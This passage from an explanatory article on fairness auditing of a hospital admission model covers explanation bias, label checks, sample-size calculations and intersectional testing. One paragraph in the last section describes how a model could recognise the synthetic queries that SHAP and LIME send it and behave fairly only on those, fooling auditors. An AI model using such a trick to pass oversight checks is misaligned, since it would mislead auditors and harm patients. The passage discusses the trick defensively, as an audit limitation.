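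An explanation method may work less well for one group than for another. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, 2025) tested widely used attribution methods on three tasks and five language models. The explanations differed significantly by gender in faithfulness, robustness and complexity, even when the models had been trained on particularly unbiased data. An apparent gap between groups in a model's reasons could therefore come from the explanation method, and training the model to close that gap might not make it any fairer.

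Attributions are often unavailable for a commercial language model. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* proposes asking the model to justify its decision and then to justify the opposite decision in the same case. A program turns both texts into lists of numbers and calculates one minus their cosine similarity. A result near zero means the model wrote almost the same justification for both, so its explanation reveals little about why it made the decision. A high result is weaker evidence that the explanation is informative, since a model can write two very different justifications without having used either to decide. If the average result differs between groups, the explanations may be more informative for one group than for another.

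### Checking the label

The first five tests use hospital admission as the correct answer. The sixth compares admission with an independent measure of need, because a model can predict the wrong thing equally well for both sexes and still be unfair. The care-management algorithm, for example, was unfair because it predicted cost rather than need.

Suppose that among the 700 patients of each sex whom doctors sent home, 30 women and 10 men came back seriously ill within three days. The version with both penalties had flagged 6 of these women and 4 of these men. If the hospital counts all 40 returning patients as urgent, the model flagged 231 of 330 urgent women (70%) and 235 of 310 urgent men (76%), and the equal opportunity gap rises from 0.02 to 0.06.

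Doctors had missed more sick women than sick men, and the model had learned from their decisions. With more work on the penalties, the model could agree with the doctors equally often for both sexes and still miss more sick women than sick men. The new measure can also be wrong, since some patients may have gone to another hospital. But its errors probably have different causes from those in the admission records, so comparing the two is useful.

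### Small groups and sample size

The seventh test repeats the outcome measures for intersections of groups, such as older women. Suppose that, among the hospital's patients over 75, the version with both penalties identifies 36 of 60 urgent cases among women (60%) and 49 of 70 among men (70%). The gap is 10 points, as large as the one that prompted the intervention, but its 95% interval runs from −6 to 26 points. That interval is too wide for the hospital to conclude either that there is a real gap or that the model is fair to older women.

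An auditor can work out in advance how many patients a comparison needs. Suppose the true shares found are 80% and 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of true cases in each group should be about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.8 − 0.7)² = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01 ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The invented hospital has 300 urgent patients of each sex, which is just enough. If the difference were half as large, 80% against 75%, the test would need about 1,090 cases per group.

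The 290 cases needed in each group are people who have the condition, so the total number of records must be larger. If 30% of patients are urgent, finding 290 cases takes about 970 patients per group. If 5% are urgent, it takes 5,800. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, make the same point about equalized odds, where the effective sample size is the number of true cases in the smaller group.

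Roy's team also tested an audit on artificial patient data covering 16 diseases and 15 characteristics, such as income and insurance. Characteristics with larger gaps produced significant gaps more often, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation rose to 0.78 when the team divided each gap by the smallest one the data could reliably detect. Whether an audit finds a significant gap therefore depends partly on whether the groups have enough patients.

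Samples from real medical datasets can include few patients from some groups. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of a study of acute kidney injury with 20,413 people. A standard calculation sets the minimum for developing a model at 511 people, but a random sample of that size would include only about 40 Black and 13 Asian patients, counting both those with the condition and those without it.

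*Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports error rates only for groups with at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases. In a diabetes dataset, its two smallest racial groups have 43 and 31 readmissions. If the model found about 75% of readmissions, a gap in that rate between groups of this size would need to be at least about 29 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

The same paper shows why auditors should publish intervals as well as verdicts. In repeated audits of the same models under different numerical settings, the verdict was whether each gap passed a cut-off of 0.05. The verdict changed in 6 of the 17 cases where the 95% interval included the cut-off, and in none of the 43 where it didn't.

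A single threshold for groups of every size is also unreliable. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) found that a fixed threshold did not consistently identify violations for intersecting groups in the COMPAS and Adult data, and proposed a test that adjusts for group size. Auditors also need to limit how many intersections they test. Two sexes, six racial groups and three age bands make 36 combinations, and 36 tests at the 5% level would produce about two false positives on average if the model were fair to everyone. Choosing a few intersections in advance, as Roy's team did, reduces this problem.

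### What each result permits

Once a version has passed the check on predictive value, its result falls into one of four cells.

| | Outcomes more equal | Outcomes not more equal |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons more alike | Both improved. Credit the explanation penalty for the outcomes only if it narrowed the gap alone, or narrowed it further when added to the outcome penalty. | The model reasons more consistently, but there is no evidence of fairer outcomes. Look for the cause of the gap in the label or in real differences between the groups. |
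| Reasons not more alike | Outcomes became fairer by another route. Check for reasons that cancel and for decisions that depend on the protected attribute. | There is no evidence of either benefit. Check whether the sample was large enough to detect one. |

The version with both penalties produced fairer outcomes and more similar reasons, but the fairer outcomes can't be attributed to the explanation penalty. Used alone, that penalty made reasons more similar without detectably changing outcomes, whereas the outcome penalty alone made outcomes fairer without detectably changing how similar the reasons were.

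Wang and colleagues found both of these patterns in real data.

The hospital should report outcomes as "not more equal" only if the interval for the change rules out a useful improvement. If the interval is too wide to rule one out, the hospital should report the result as undecided.

### What the tests cannot settle

No set of tests on explanations can certify that a model reasons fairly. Popoola and Sheppard argue this with the example of a model that behaves fairly on the records an auditor uses to generate explanations but unfairly on real people. The explanations reflect only the fair behaviour, so they reveal no problem. A developer who wants to deceive the auditor could exploit this, because SHAP and LIME often query a model with artificial records that it could learn to recognise. Checking decisions about a random sample of real patients makes unequal outcomes much harder to hide,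 though the reasons given for those decisions could still be misleading.

The swap test has a different limit. It changes the entry for sex and leaves the entry for ambulance arrival unchanged, but a woman might have arrived by ambulance if people had taken her symptoms as seriously as a man's. Whether the altered record should include that change depends on a causal model of what sex affects. The data alone can't provide that model, because they show each patient with only one sex.

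Errors caused by wrong assumptions about proxies may also go unnoticed. Roy's team tested a diagnostic that shifts a model's suspected proxies towards another group's average, to judge whether a gap between groups comes from the model's use of proxies or from faulty labels. It was right in all 144 cases where its assumptions held. When the team gave it the wrong list of proxies, it missed all 48 cases in which the model's use of proxies caused the gap, and nothing in its output showed that it had failed.

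Which version is best can also depend on the outcome measure. In the invented example, the outcome penalty narrowed the equal opportunity gap from 0.10 to 0.02 but widened the gap in false alarms from 0 to 0.03. The hospital has to decide which gap matters more.

Roy and colleagues choose a measure by asking what action the score triggers and how much harm each kind of error does. For a sepsis alarm, they compare missed cases at a fixed alarm rate, because even an hour's delay in treatment can lead to deaths. The invented hospital needs the same comparison because the model flags 319 women with the outcome penalty instead of 280, and it may have found some of the additional urgent cases just by raising more alarms. If the hospital has staff for only the original 590 flags, it should compare all four versions at 590 flags.
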